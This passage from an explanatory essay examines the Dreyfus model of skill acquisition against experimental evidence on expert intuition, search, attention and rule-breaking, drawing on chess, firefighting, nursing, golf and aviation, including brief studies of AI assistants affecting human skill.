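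The Dreyfus brothers thought people learned through their emotional responses to success and failure, which strengthened perspectives that worked and weakened those that failed. Patricia Benner, who applied the model to nursing, found that student nurses who stayed emotionally uninvolved stopped developing and eventually burned out trying to keep track of all the rules.

A proficient driver on a rainy day feels in the seat of her pants that she is going too fast, but she still has to decide whether to brake or ease off the accelerator. According to Stuart Dreyfus, learners can see the goal before they know the best response because there are far fewer ways of seeing a situation than of reacting to it, so seeing the goal takes less experience. Once she is an expert, her foot lifts from the accelerator and puts the right pressure on the brake without her comparing alternatives.

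An expert driver can lose her ease if she moves from the United States to England. Her habits will turn her toward oncoming traffic, and she will have to keep reminding herself which side to drive on. Rousse and Dreyfus regard this as a return to calculative rationality, the application of rules to separate facts, and they expect her to drive more clumsily than usual.

### Deliberative rationality

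*Mind Over Machine* also describes a kind of reflection specific to experts, which the brothers called deliberative rationality and Rousse and Dreyfus renamed "perspectival deliberation". The expert already has an intuition about the situation and tries to test or improve it. If two perspectives come to mind, the expert may imagine where each would lead and compare the results. If a perspective makes the expert uneasy, they may concentrate on details that seem unimportant, in case another way of seeing the situation emerges. A chess player who does this may suddenly see the opponent's plan.

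Rousse and Dreyfus's most dramatic example is a forest fire at Mann Gulch, Montana, in August 1949. Wagner Dodge was leading a crew of airborne firefighters uphill through grass two and a half feet tall, with flames 30 feet high about 200 yards behind them. At first the grass was just in their way. Then Dodge set fire to it and told his men to lie down in the burned patch. They thought he had lost his mind, and none of them did it. He survived in the ashes, while thirteen of the crew died and two others escaped.

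Rousse and Dreyfus suggest that Dodge attended to the grass until he saw it as a possible refuge. This is a conjecture about his thinking. They also credit him with background knowledge of how fires behave, so he could instead have quickly worked out the escape by ordinary reasoning from the fact that burned ground cannot burn again. The episode shows that an expert under extreme pressure can find a solution that others cannot see, but it does not settle how he found it.

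### The evidence for the model

The Dreyfus brothers based their 1980 stages partly on performers' descriptions, including the ethnographer David Sudnow's detailed account of learning to improvise jazz at the piano, which traced how patterns of sound changed their meaning for him. They adapted his findings to language learning because more readers would have experience of it. For chess they used the psychologist Adriaan de Groot's work on how beginners and experienced players see the board, and for flying they used interviews with pilots and instruction manuals. Sudnow's account is rich evidence about one learner, but the language example is an analogy with his experience, and neither his account nor the pilot interviews could show that everyone passes through the same stages in the same order.

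The Dreyfus brothers justified their distrust of laboratories by citing a study by Vladimir Konečni and Ebbe Ebbesen of judges who set bail and passed sentence. In the laboratory, the judges followed published guidelines. In court, when they did not know they were being studied, they relied heavily on the recommendations of attorneys and probation officers. The study gives good reason to be cautious about artificial experiments. But a rule simpler than the guidelines can easily describe a judge who regularly adopts the probation officer's recommendation.

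The brothers cited some laboratory results to support their view. In Peter Wason's card-selection task, each card has a letter on one side and a number on the other. A person sees four cards showing A, D, 4 and 7, and must decide which to turn over to test the rule that a vowel always has an even number on the reverse. The answer is A and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number breaks the rule. The 4 is irrelevant, because the rule allows any letter behind it. Most people choose A and 4, or only A.

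In a 1972 version, people imagined that they were postal workers checking the rule that a sealed letter must have a 5d (fivepenny) stamp. They saw the backs of two envelopes, one sealed and one unsealed, and the fronts of two others, one with a 5d stamp and one with a 4d stamp. The correct choices were the sealed envelope and the one with the 4d stamp. Of the 24 people who tried both this task and an abstract one with arbitrary symbols, 22 solved the postal version and seven solved the abstract one.

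Since the logic was the same, familiarity made the difference, and the brothers took this as a sign that human intelligence depends on concrete experience. They used the result to argue against the view, which they attributed to Jean Piaget's followers, that people become proficient by moving from the concrete to the abstract. But the experiment did not follow anyone acquiring a skill. It also does not exclude rules, since people who already knew how the post office charged for letters could have applied a rule they had used before. And in some fields, experts think more abstractly than novices. In *Towards an alternative to Benner's theory of expert intuition in nursing*, Gobet and Chassy point to physics, where experts solve problems using deep principles and novices work from superficial, concrete features.

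In the brothers' own demonstration, Julio Kaplan, an international master (one level below grandmaster), played a series of chess games against a slightly weaker player of master strength. He played at five seconds a move while adding numbers that he heard at about one per second. Kaplan "more than held his own", and Stuart Dreyfus describes his play as fluid and coordinated, although adding left him no time to analyse or plan.

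The demonstration makes it hard to believe that strong chess consists only of conscious calculation, but it is much weaker evidence about whether calculation helps. It involved one player, and the natural comparison would be with Kaplan's results against the same opponent without the adding. If Kaplan was 100 rating points stronger, for instance, the Elo formula gives him an expected score of about 0.64 per game without distraction. He could have held his own, scoring a little over half, while playing noticeably worse than usual.

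Gobet and Chassy call the test informal and report that well-controlled experiments with similar second tasks found that play got substantially worse. Baddeley (1996) and his co-workers briefly showed positions from master games to players of widely varying strength and tested their recall. Preventing the players from silently talking to themselves did not affect recall, but it got worse when they tapped on a keypad, which occupies visual and spatial memory, or produced random letters, which occupies general attention. Chess skill therefore draws on attention even when players first take in a position, which the Dreyfuses thought experts did intuitively.

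### The dispute over whether the stages exist

Gobet and Chassy also object that researchers have documented the stages poorly. Benner's largest study assigned nurses to stages by years of experience and supervisors' judgements, and neither always matches actual expertise. Developmental psychologists have found it difficult to show that any stages are real, and doing so takes a great deal of quantitative data. In *Three Views on Expertise*, Gobet (2017) adds that the Dreyfus brothers argued mostly from philosophy, thought experiments, anecdotes and their readers' intuitions.

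Their other objection is that the model has a problem whether its stages classify people or pieces of behaviour. A person can be fluent in one part of a field and hesitant in another, so one stage may not describe them. If the stages classify only pieces of behaviour, the model explains much less, and it makes little sense to ask how long a nurse takes to reach a stage.

Stuart Dreyfus classes a Class A chess player as competent, a master as proficient and a grandmaster as expert. But ratings rise point by point, and the rating system marks no change in kind between a player at 2190 and one at 2210. The classification also fits poorly with Kaplan's games, in which a player below grandmaster strength did well with almost no chance to deliberate.

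Gobet wrote in the *Journal of Expertise* in 2018 that the Dreyfus brothers believed experts neither search ahead nor think analytically. Stuart Dreyfus and Rousse (2018) called this a caricature in *Commentary on Fernand Gobet's (2018) "The Future of Expertise"*. They pointed to the section on deliberative rationality in the brothers' book, where a chess master puts "calculation in the service of intuition". They also noted that the book's best-known sentence says experts do not solve problems or make decisions "when things are proceeding normally", which limits the claim to normal conditions. They did not discuss whether the stages exist.

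Gobet (2018), in *Reply to Dreyfus and Rousse (2018)*, quoted another passage from the same book, where the brothers wrote that an expert's deliberation "does not require calculative problem solving". He concluded that they had said both that experts calculate in unusual situations and that they do not, without explaining when each applies. Rousse and Dreyfus partly answer him in their 2021 chapter, where they say that experts calculate when a situation is so new that no perspective occurs to them, and reflect on their intuitions when one does occur and there is time. This removes the contradiction but makes the model harder to test, because researchers need a way to identify a "normal" situation that does not depend on whether the expert calculated. There is direct evidence on the separate question of whether experts calculate in familiar positions.

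Rousse and Dreyfus concede that a talented musician who starts by copying others may skip the novice stage, and that an expert may move up and down all five stages during one performance. They have in effect chosen the second side of Gobet and Chassy's dilemma, treating the stages as ways of performing. The claim that the stages come in order could still hold if it means that, within one kind of situation, people come to see what matters before they know intuitively what to do. The descriptions that the Dreyfus brothers collected are not enough to test this. Researchers would have to follow learners through many encounters with the same kind of situation, much as Tenison and Anderson did with pyramid problems.

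### Aids that help now and hinder later

The 1980 report ends by warning training designers that an intricate aid may improve performance at one stage yet keep the learner from reaching the next, or even "encourage regression to a lower one". This may be because, in the later model, a competent learner advances by choosing a perspective and living with the result, and an aid that makes the choice takes that experience away. Rousse and Dreyfus note that many learners already get stuck at competence because they find rules and procedures comforting.

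The brothers offered no data for the warning, but researchers have since tested similar ideas with AI. Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin ran a randomised trial, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), with 52 programmers who had to learn an unfamiliar Python library. Half could use an AI assistant while they wrote code with the library. In a quiz afterwards, without the assistant, the AI group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The AI group finished the coding slightly sooner, but the difference could have been chance, so the assistant did not clearly provide even the short-term benefit that the brothers had in mind.

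Participants who had the assistant write their code tended to score badly, while those who asked it for explanations or asked it conceptual questions did much better. This fits the idea that learners need to do the thinking themselves, but participants chose how to use the assistant, and the more capable or curious ones may have chosen differently. The trial also covered only one session, and its quiz on a library measured early knowledge, so it cannot show whether the assistant would speed up or slow down anyone's progress to proficiency.

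In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues examined whether experienced doctors' skill regresses after they start using AI. Four Polish centres had introduced AI to help doctors spot polyps during colonoscopies. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after, a large drop for people who had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Because the study was observational, changes in the patients or the doctors' workload may account for part of the drop. If the AI did cause it, then even well-established perceptual skill can decline within months when people use AI to help them look.

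## Do experts act without thinking?

The Dreyfus brothers claimed that under normal conditions experts neither solve problems nor make decisions, but "do what normally works". In a passage quoted in *The Roles of Intuition & Reflection in Skill & Expertise*, Hubert Dreyfus measured skill by a person's ability to act appropriately in situations that "might once have been problems" but no longer are. If "normal" conditions are simply those that no longer pose problems for the expert, the claim is true by definition. A fair test would use situations that experts meet regularly and check whether thinking improves their performance.

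Chess players think ahead, working through their own moves and the opponent's replies, which psychologists call search. Stuart Dreyfus accepted this in 1982, but Dreyfus and Rousse recall that he gave two reasons for giving it little weight. He thought chess was unusual because the board shows everything that matters, so a master can judge an imagined position as easily as a real one. He also argued that search cannot be crucial even in chess, because strong masters still play at expert level with only ten seconds a move.

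### How a pattern can suggest a move

Adriaan de Groot, whose work the brothers drew on, asked chess players in the 1940s to think aloud while they chose a move. Grandmasters seldom considered more than 100 continuations. *Role of pattern recognition and search in expert decision making* (Gobet, 2004) gives the number of legal continuations from an average middlegame position as about 1.8 billion at a depth of six plies, where a ply is one move by one player. The grandmasters did not search reliably deeper than candidate masters (players rated 2000 to 2200), but they chose better moves. De Groot found a much clearer difference in memory. After seeing a position from a real game for a few seconds, strong players could put nearly all the pieces back in place, while weaker players could not.

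In 1973, William Chase and Herbert Simon explained both results by proposing that experts can hold no more items in mind than anyone else, but that each item can be a "chunk", a familiar group of pieces. Many chunks also bring a possible action to mind. For example, a certain arrangement of pawns in front of the enemy king may suggest an attack that begins by giving up a bishop. Simon thought intuition was nothing more than this kind of recognition. Researchers roughly estimate from computer simulations that a grandmaster needs between 10,000 and 300,000 chunks.

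Chase and Simon's chunks contained at most five or six pieces, but later experiments showed that masters use larger patterns and memorise new positions faster than their theory allowed. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that frequently used chunks grow into templates. A template has a fixed core, such as the usual arrangement of king, rook and pawns after castling, and slots for details that vary, such as the bishop's position.

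In *Expertise and Intuition*, Gobet and Chassy describe a computer model of this process called CHREST. The program first builds a network of tests by scanning positions from master games. When it looks at a board, its simulated eye lands on a square and takes in at most 25 squares around it, and the program sorts the pieces there through the network until it reaches a stored chunk. It keeps track of up to three chunks at a time and uses the largest to decide where to look next. Learning a new chunk takes 8 seconds of simulated time, but filling a slot in a template takes a quarter of a second, so a program with many templates can memorise a position quickly. The simulated eye rested on each point for 272 milliseconds on average, compared with 260 for human masters.

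The theory adds search to explain how recognition leads to a decision. The patterns on the board suggest a few moves, and the player imagines making one of them. Patterns in the imagined position then suggest the opponent's replies and indicate who stands better. Once that judgement is clear, the player can stop and either accept the move or try another. The player therefore uses search to check the moves that recognition suggests, but relies on recognition at every step of the search.

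CHUMP, a variant of CHREST, chose moves by recognition alone, without checking them, and played badly. Gobet and Chassy attribute this to its inability to look ahead, but also note that it learned only a small part of what chess experts know, so its failure is weak evidence about how far a human master could get by recognition.

Recognising patterns seems to help long before anyone becomes an expert. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026), a news report, describes a Mexican study of 51 students with 6 to 24 months of basic chess training. The students saw 40 positions for five seconds each, half from strong players' games and half random, and rebuilt them from memory. They did better on the real positions, and their accuracy on these explained 35 per cent of the differences in their estimated ratings. Tests of planning and mental flexibility did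 not predict the ratings. In the Dreyfus model, learners also recognise patterns early, but they use rules to decide how to act on them.

Masters also play many moves from memory, especially in the opening. In *Measuring Chess Experts' Single-Use Sequence Knowledge*, Chassy and Gobet (2011) examined 76,562 games from 2008 to find where one player first departed from published opening sequences. They assumed that this player knew the moves up to that point, and estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. This may be an overestimate, since a player can find a standard move without having learned it. As the Dreyfus brothers claimed, a master playing a memorised opening doesn't solve a problem or make much of a decision. But "in this exact position, play this move" is a strict rule, because a beginner with a list could follow it.

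### Stored parts or whole situations

Simon and the Dreyfuses were bitter opponents over AI, yet they agreed that expert intuition is fast, depends on perception and takes a great deal of practice. Simon thought that a chess expert recognises parts of a position, while the Dreyfuses thought that the expert sees the whole position as similar to earlier ones. They wrote that a player stores a position as "an unanalyzable whole".

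The Dreyfus brothers had a good objection to Simon's theory. The chunks in a position may suggest different moves, and the theory did not explain how a player chooses among them. The program CHUMP chose by counting how many chunks favoured a move and how often the move had accompanied each one in training. Human players can choose by searching ahead. The brothers also objected that Simon defined a chunk without reference to the rest of the position, although the same group of pawns can be strong in one game and irrelevant in another. Templates partly meet this objection because they are larger than chunks and can store typical plans.

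When chess pieces are scattered at random, masters' advantage in remembering positions shrinks greatly, but a small advantage remains. We would expect this if masters recognise parts of a position, because a few familiar groups will turn up by chance. Recognising whole situations should help little, since a random position does not resemble any game. The Dreyfus brothers could reply that recalling a position is a different task from playing it, and that a master may fall back on recognising parts when the whole makes no sense.

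Another experiment supports the idea that players perceive positions as wholes. Nancy Cooke and colleagues gave players a general description of a position, which improved their recall if they heard it before seeing the board but not afterwards. The players were apparently using an overall idea of the position to organise what they saw. Results like this led Gobet and Simon to develop templates, which resemble the Dreyfus brothers' remembered situations much more than the original chunks did. The remaining disagreement is mainly about whether large patterns are built from smaller ones. Evidence from eye movements and recall supports Simon's view that they are, though it comes mostly from memory tasks.

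Experts' inability to explain their intuitions does not show whether they rely on chunks and templates or on stored wholes, because people could not inspect either. A link between a chunk and a move is closer to one of Anderson's productions than to a beginner's rule.

### How far ahead experts look

De Groot had compared grandmasters mainly with candidate masters, who are already strong players. In *Chess Players’ Thinking Revisited*, Gobet (1998) repeated the experiment with 48 Swiss players who covered a wider range of skill, using one of de Groot's positions. The players thought aloud and had up to 30 minutes to find the best move.

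| Players (rating) | Different first moves considered | Positions examined | Average depth (plies) | Initial look (minutes) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masters (2200–2450) | 3.2 | 58 | 5.0 | 1.1 |
| Candidate masters (2000–2200) | 4.8 | 58 | 4.6 | 2.3 |
| Class A (1800–2000) | 6.5 | 57 | 3.7 | 1.6 |
| Class B (1600–1800) | 4.8 | 34 | 2.9 | 4.2 |

Masters considered fewer moves than weaker players and followed them further. The differences in the number of positions examined were small and could have been due to chance. Average depth rose by about 0.6 plies for every 200 rating points, but the longest line, 23 plies, came from a Class A player who apparently could not judge the position until he had reached a very simple endgame.

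Players' ratings explained 29 per cent of the variation in the quality of the chosen moves, and still explained 18 per cent after Gobet allowed for how much and how deeply each player had searched. Stronger players therefore had an advantage besides search, probably recognition. But the masters took 11 minutes on average to choose a move, so they were certainly solving a problem.

The position may also have been too easy to require much search from masters. Campitelli and Gobet (2004) used complex positions and found a strong effect of skill on the depth and speed of search and on the number of positions examined. For strong masters, these figures were sometimes ten times as high as in earlier studies. They concluded that experts rely on recognition or search depending on the task. Earlier results had been confusing partly because researchers used positions of different difficulty. In one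 study by Pertti Saariluoma, for example, players rated around 2200 examined 52 positions on average, while an international master and a grandmaster examined 23.

Template theory can explain why search might rise and then fall with skill. Patterns that suggest moves help players look further ahead, while patterns that show which side is better reduce the need to do so. Players who learn the two kinds at different times will search more at some levels than at others. This explanation is reasonable, but it could fit almost any relation between skill and search.

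More recent studies support the link between skill and search. Connors, Burns and Campitelli, in *Expertise in complex decision making*, repeated de Groot's study with 22 players and found that grandmasters and international masters searched faster than weaker players. They still judged that the results supported his overall conclusions. Outside chess, *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (2023) reports that people planned further ahead as they got better at an unfamiliar board game. The researchers fitted a model of search to people's moves, so they did not have to rely on what players said about their thoughts.

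Thinking-aloud experiments may also exaggerate how much experts think, because the instructions ask for the best move and the players know that someone is listening. Russek et al. (2025) avoided this problem by studying how long players took over moves in online games. They used a chess program to measure how much deep search improved on shallow search in each position, and found that players thought longer where the improvement was greater. Players seem to decide when thinking is worthwhile. This fits a weaker form of the Dreyfuses' claim, in which experts act on intuition when it is good enough, but experts would then have to judge whether their intuition is good enough.

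### Playing fast and playing distracted

If search mattered little, experts should play almost as well in a hurry. Several results point that way. In the study by Campitelli and Gobet, a grandmaster solved nearly half of a set of problems within 10 seconds, while a weak club player solved fewer than 5 per cent. Bruce Burns found in 2004 that results in speed chess, with about 5 seconds a move, shared 81 per cent of their variance with ordinary ratings, based on about 3 minutes a move, so people who are good at slow chess are nearly always good at fast chess.

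A high correlation between players' results in fast and slow chess only means that they keep roughly the same order, and they could all play much worse at speed. In 2003, Christopher Chabris and Eliot Hearst compared rapid and slow games by the same 23 grandmasters and found substantially more and larger blunders in the rapid games, though the play was still very strong. Stuart Dreyfus was therefore right that masters can play at a high level without much time to calculate, but wrong to infer that calculation adds little. A small loss of quality matters a great deal against an equally good opponent, and players may still do some quick searching in fast games.

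Distracting players is a more direct way to interfere with thinking. Trevor Robbins, Alan Baddeley and colleagues did this in the controlled experiments that Gobet and Chassy cited against Julio Kaplan's games. They used tactical positions, which require short, exact calculation. A second task that occupied general attention hurt strong players' choices about as much as weak players'. If strong players relied less on deliberate thought, the task should have hurt them less. The Dreyfuses could object that players would be expected to calculate in tactical positions, and that long-range planning may be more intuitive. Gobet and Chassy reply that nearly every game between masters has moments when tactics are crucial, so an expert who neglected tactics would lose.

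### First ideas and second thoughts

Experts might also think without gaining much from it. In a 2003 study of handball players, Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab proposed that experienced people generate only a few options, usually with the best one first, and do well to choose it. They called this strategy "take the first". The grandmaster Vincent Keymer described something similar in a 2023 interview, saying that in a position he knows, "my feeling tells me what to do".

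Zoltán Medvegy and colleagues tested the strategy in 2022 with 34 chess players, including grandmasters. They generated an average of about three moves per position. The first was usually better than the second, and the second better than the third. The strongest players' choices were as good under time pressure as without it.

Raab, Klenk and colleagues (2026), in *Intuitive Choices in Chess Option-Generation are Task and Expertise Dependent*, repeated the study with 92 players who were mostly weaker than the original ones. In each of four positions, the players had 15 seconds to choose a move, 45 seconds to add alternatives, and four minutes to calculate and settle on the best. They generated 2.2 moves on average and kept their first choice in only 37 per cent of cases. The first moves were not reliably better than the later ones. Better players tended to list more moves, although Raab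 and colleagues had expected them to list fewer.

Raab and colleagues conclude that "take the first" becomes reliable only at higher levels of skill, which agrees with the Dreyfuses' idea that trustworthy intuition comes late. However, the evidence for the highest level comes from the original study, with only about ten players in each group, and from the same four positions.

Jerad Moxley, Anders Ericsson and colleagues got a different result in 2012. They asked stronger and weaker tournament players to think aloud about tactical problems with one clear best move, then used a chess program to compare the first move each player mentioned with the move they finally chose. Both groups chose significantly better moves after thinking, on easy problems as well as hard ones. This is some of the best evidence against the Dreyfus brothers' view, because the experts gained even on problems they should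 have found most comfortable. But the first move a player mentions may not be the one they would have played at once, and problems with a single best move reward calculation more than most positions do.

### When a familiar solution hides a better one

People who do what normally works may overlook something better. Psychologists call this the Einstellung effect. Abraham Luchins demonstrated it in 1942 using puzzles about measuring water with jugs. After five puzzles that needed the same long method, over 80 per cent of people used it again on puzzles that had a much shorter solution.

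Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet (2008), in *Inflexibility of experts*, looked for the effect in strong chess players. They used a position in which White could win in five moves by "smothered mate", a famous sequence that most players learn when young, or in three by a less familiar checkmate. In smothered mate, White gives up the queen to force an enemy piece onto the king's last escape square, then delivers checkmate with a knight. They asked players to find the shortest win, with no time limit. Players who missed it then saw the same position with one black bishop moved, so that smothered mate no longer worked but the shorter win did. A separate group of weaker players saw only the second version.

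| Players | Found the short win when the familiar one was also possible | Found it when the familiar one was not possible |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 100% | Not tested |
| International masters | 50% | 100% |
| Masters | 18% | 100% |
| Candidate masters | 0% | 100% |
| Class A | Not tested | 63% |
| Class B | Not tested | 13% |
| Class C (1400–1600) | Not tested | 0% |

The familiar solution made masters perform like Class B players, who are about 600 rating points weaker. Twelve strong players who saw both solutions underestimated this effect. They predicted that 74 per cent of masters and 59 per cent of candidate masters would find the shorter one.

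Everyone, including the grandmasters, noticed smothered mate first and then looked for something shorter. Those who failed searched for about as long as those who succeeded, typically 7 to 10 seconds, and the grandmasters did better because they found more in that time. This supports the view that experts recognize a possible move and then check it, and it also resembles what the Dreyfuses called deliberative rationality. It is hard to reconcile with the idea that the best performers simply act on the first response that comes to them.

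The experiment does not show that familiar responses usually harm experts. Smothered mate also wins by force, so choosing it in a real game would not hurt the player. Saariluoma had earlier used problems in which the familiar solution was clearly worse. Players chose the best solution only 11 per cent of the time, compared with 69 per cent when he moved a piece to rule out the familiar one. His groups had only six players each.

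Bilalić and his co-workers also tracked players' eyes in a related experiment. Players who had found the familiar solution sincerely said that they were looking for a better one, but this was misleading, since their eyes kept returning to the squares that mattered for the solution they already had.

### Fire commanders

The strongest support for the Dreyfuses from outside the laboratory comes from the psychologist Gary Klein. He and his colleagues interviewed commanders of city fire crews about emergencies they had recently handled. The commanders insisted that they had not made choices or weighed alternatives. They recognised what type of fire they faced, and then usually knew what to do.

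*Decision Making in Action* (Klein, Orasanu and colleagues, 1993) presents Klein's recognition-primed decision model of how experienced people act. An experienced person who recognises a situation understands which goals are realistic, which cues matter, what to expect next, and what people typically do. In the simplest case, the person takes the typical action. If there is time, the person first imagines carrying it out. If something would go wrong, they change the action or consider the next most typical one. Unexpected events are a sign that the person has misread the situation.

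In one case, a commander saw through a basement window that a fire had started in the laundry chute of a four-storey building. There was no smoke at the front, so he concluded that the fire was new and sent crews to the first and second floors to put it out from above. They reported that it had already passed them. He returned to the front, saw smoke coming from under the roof, and realised that the fire had reached the top floor. He stopped the attack, ordered a search for residents and called for another unit. His crews got everyone out, but the building burned. In Klein's account, the commander made each decision based on how he understood the fire, without comparing plans.

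In the first study by Klein's team, commanders with an average of 23 years' experience made 80 per cent of 156 decisions by recognition. When the team looked only at difficult command decisions, the figure was 58 per cent for experts and 46 per cent for novices. Design engineers, who were not in a hurry, used recognition in 60 per cent of difficult decisions. The researchers counted a decision as analytical if there was any sign that the person had compared two options, even briefly, so these figures probably do not overstate the use of recognition.

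These results support the Dreyfuses on one important point. Theories of rational choice assumed that people list their options and compare them, but experienced people often don't. Klein's figures do not measure how often people act without thinking, however. A commander who imagines a plan, finds a flaw and changes the plan has solved a problem, yet Klein's team counted this as recognition. In one forest fire, the staff had picked a road for moving crews when one of them pointed out that a small change in the wind would bring the fire across it. They switched to a less convenient road without comparing the two side by side, but they had thought carefully about the first.

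The evidence also depends on commanders' memories of stressful events. Klein acknowledged that he could not rule out that they had compared options unconsciously, but argued that anyone who thinks they did should have to prove it. The counts show only which method people used, not whether another would have worked better. From his studies, Klein thought people were more likely to rely on recognition when they were experienced and short of time, and on analysis when problems involved abstract data or they had to justify their choice to others. Chess players with plenty of time are somewhere in between, which may be why both sides can find support in chess.

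### Attention to one's own movements

Choosing what to do is different from carrying it out. A tennis player may think hard about where to serve without thinking about how to move her elbow. The Dreyfus brothers' examples of experts who perform worse when they reflect, such as the pilots and the typist, are mostly about carrying out a skill.

In 2001, Sian Beilock and Thomas Carr reported that skilled golfers described how to putt in more detail than novices did, but remembered less about a putt they had just made. They inferred that skilled putting runs without step-by-step attention and so leaves little memory of it. They then trained people with little golf experience and put them under pressure to perform well. Those who had practised normally, or with a distracting second task, putted worse under pressure. Those who had practised in front of a video camera, which got them used to being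 self-conscious, did not. The result suggests that pressure harms a practised movement by making people pay attention to it, although the trained participants were far from expert.

In 2002 Beilock, Carr and two colleagues found that experienced golfers putted better while listening for a particular tone than while attending to their swing and saying "stop" as it ended. Experienced footballers dribbled worse with their right foot when they had to keep track of which side of the foot was touching the ball. The same instruction helped them with their weaker left foot, and it helped novices with either foot. Attending to a movement can therefore help or harm the same player, depending on how practised the movement is. This fits both the Dreyfuses' account of expertise and Fitts and Posner's autonomous stage.

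Barbara Montero, a former professional ballet dancer, argues that such experiments prove less than they seem to. Athletes do not normally track which side of the foot touches the ball or announce the end of a swing, so telling them to do so may harm their performance by directing their attention to the wrong thing. She describes dancers who attend closely to their bodies on stage, and argues that experts at their best often think about what they are doing. Her cases show that performers can think about what they are doing and still excel. But like the Dreyfuses' cases, they rely on performers' own accounts, and cannot show that the thinking caused the excellence.

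In 2016, Wayne Christensen, John Sutton and Doris McIlwain offered a way to combine the findings. On their theory, automatic processes control the details of a movement while deliberate control sets strategy, and deliberate control plays a larger part as the task gets harder. A mountain biker, for example, can balance by habit while deciding which line to take through the next corner. The theory also explains why skilled golfers remember little about a putt. If they were thinking about the slope of the green, they would not remember how they had moved the club. Unlike the Dreyfus brothers' account, the theory predicts that a distraction should harm experts' performance little on an easy stretch and much more on a difficult one, even if they know both well.

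### The dispute over concepts

From 2005, Hubert Dreyfus and the philosopher John McDowell debated whether skilled action involves concepts, the general ideas that people use to think and give reasons. Dreyfus held that an absorbed expert responds directly to what the situation calls for, and that concepts enter only when the expert steps back to reflect. He cited Chuck Knoblauch, a baseball player who became unable to make routine throws to first base when he had time to think about them. McDowell agreed that reflection can spoil a skill, but denied that concepts require reflection. A person who catches a frisbee may not think about it, but he knows that he is catching it and could say so, unlike a dog that makes the same catch. Dreyfus thought that a reason given afterwards might be invented, since it need not have played any part in the action. Montero and Cathal Evans took a position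 close to McDowell's on chess, arguing that a player's intuitive moves are rational because the player can justify them. In *Concepts without intuition lose the game*, Gobet considers both their view and Dreyfus's too extreme, since expertise in chess combines intuition with deliberate search. Experiments on search and distraction provide evidence about how much experts deliberate, but they cannot easily settle this dispute, because McDowell and Dreyfus agreed that much skilled action happens without deliberation.

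## When experts break rules, and whether it helps

Experienced people often recognise a good action at once, and sometimes it conflicts with a rule they know and ought to follow. The Dreyfus brothers' account implies that experts are often right to break the rule. Researchers have since compared what experts did when they broke rules with what the rules prescribed, and the results vary greatly between kinds of work.

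### Broken legs

Any rule uses a limited list of features, so two situations can match on all of them and still require different actions, as the learner driver finds on a steep hill. A rule-writer can add the slope, the load and the state of the clutch, but nobody can list in advance everything that might matter. Rules can cover small, closed tasks, however. A page of them is enough to play noughts and crosses without losing, because the game has only a few thousand positions.

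The American psychologist Paul Meehl gave the standard example of an exception in a 1957 essay, *When Shall We Use Our Heads Instead of the Formula?* A sociologist has a formula that uses a professor's age, academic field and introversion score to predict whether he will go to the cinema tonight, and it gives a probability of 90 per cent. Then the family doctor mentions that the professor has just broken his leg. Any sensible sociologist would drop the formula, which has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none occurred among the several hundred people it was based on. A broken-leg exception is a rare, decisive fact that a rule leaves out and that justifies departing from it.

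The exception in Meehl's example is easy to recognize, because everyone can see a plaster cast and knows that it keeps people from going out. Experts at work have to notice the unusual fact among many others and judge correctly whether it changes the outcome. They may follow the rule when it is wrong because they missed the fact, or abandon a rule that would have worked because they overrated it.

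A hypothetical example shows how much accuracy an expert can lose by seeing exceptions too often. Suppose a formula makes yes-or-no predictions, and 10 cases in every 1,000 are exceptions in which it is always wrong. It is right in 90 per cent of the other 990, so it gets 891 cases right. An expert reviews the predictions and reverses any that look like exceptions. She catches nine of the ten real ones, but also sees an exception in 5 per cent of the ordinary cases. She ends up with only about 860 right, because her 50 or so false alarms lose far more correct predictions than her nine catches gain. Catching the tenth exception would add only one more. If she raised a false alarm in only 0.5 per cent of ordinary cases, she would get about 896 right and beat the formula.

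This calculation counts all mistakes equally. A fire commander who pulls a crew out of a sound building loses some time, but leaving the crew in a collapsing building may kill them, so a commander can reasonably act on a suspicion that is probably wrong.

### Experts with good reason to depart

In 1981 Helen Altman Klein and Gary Klein, the psychologist who interviewed the fire commanders, showed people films of six rescuers performing cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), five of them trainees and one an experienced paramedic. The viewers chose which of the six they would want to resuscitate them. Experienced paramedics picked the expert 90 per cent of the time, students 50 per cent and CPR instructors only 30 per cent. The usual explanation is that the instructors looked for the person who best followed the rules they taught, and the trainees followed those rules more closely than the expert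 did.

The films are good evidence that experienced people do the task differently and that their peers can see the difference. But the Kleins did not measure which rescuer would have saved more lives, and experienced rescuers can drift from rules that matter. In 2005 Lars Wik and colleagues published recordings of ambulance crews treating 176 patients whose hearts had stopped. The crews gave no chest compressions for nearly half the time that patients had no circulation, and they pressed to an average depth of 34 millimetres when the guidelines required at least 38.

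Patricia Benner, who applied the Dreyfus model to nursing, collected many accounts of nurses acting on judgements they could not justify by any rule. In *From Novice to Expert* (1984), a psychiatric nurse says she can't always back it up when she tells a doctor a patient is psychotic, but she is never wrong. Her confidence may have been justified, but Benner did not count how often she was right.

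Other researchers could check nurses' intuitions against blood tests. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009) describes a study of nurses in a neonatal intensive care unit who detected life-threatening infections in babies before the tests came back positive. The nurses could not at first explain how they knew. Beth Crandall and Karen Getchell-Reiter questioned them closely about particular babies and identified a range of cues, some of which had not appeared in the medical literature. A few were the opposite of the signs of infection in adults, so a nurse who applied the rules for adults would have misread them. Nurses at a second hospital confirmed the cues, and the researchers turned them into a training programme. With help, the nurses could put much of their tacit knowledge into words. Kahneman and Klein do not report how often the nurses suspected an infection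 that was not there, the figure that matters most in the calculation above.

US Airways Flight 1549 is a well-documented case of an expert departing from the rules. On 15 January 2009, about two minutes after leaving LaGuardia Airport in New York, the plane hit a flock of Canada geese at 2,818 feet and lost almost all thrust in both engines. The National Transportation Safety Board's report, *Loss of Thrust in Both Engines After Encountering a Flock of Birds* (2010), reconstructs what followed from the flight recorders. About ten seconds after the collision, the captain, Chesley Sullenberger, said he was starting the auxiliary power unit, a small engine that can supply electricity when the main engines fail. Seven seconds later he asked for the checklist for a double engine failure.

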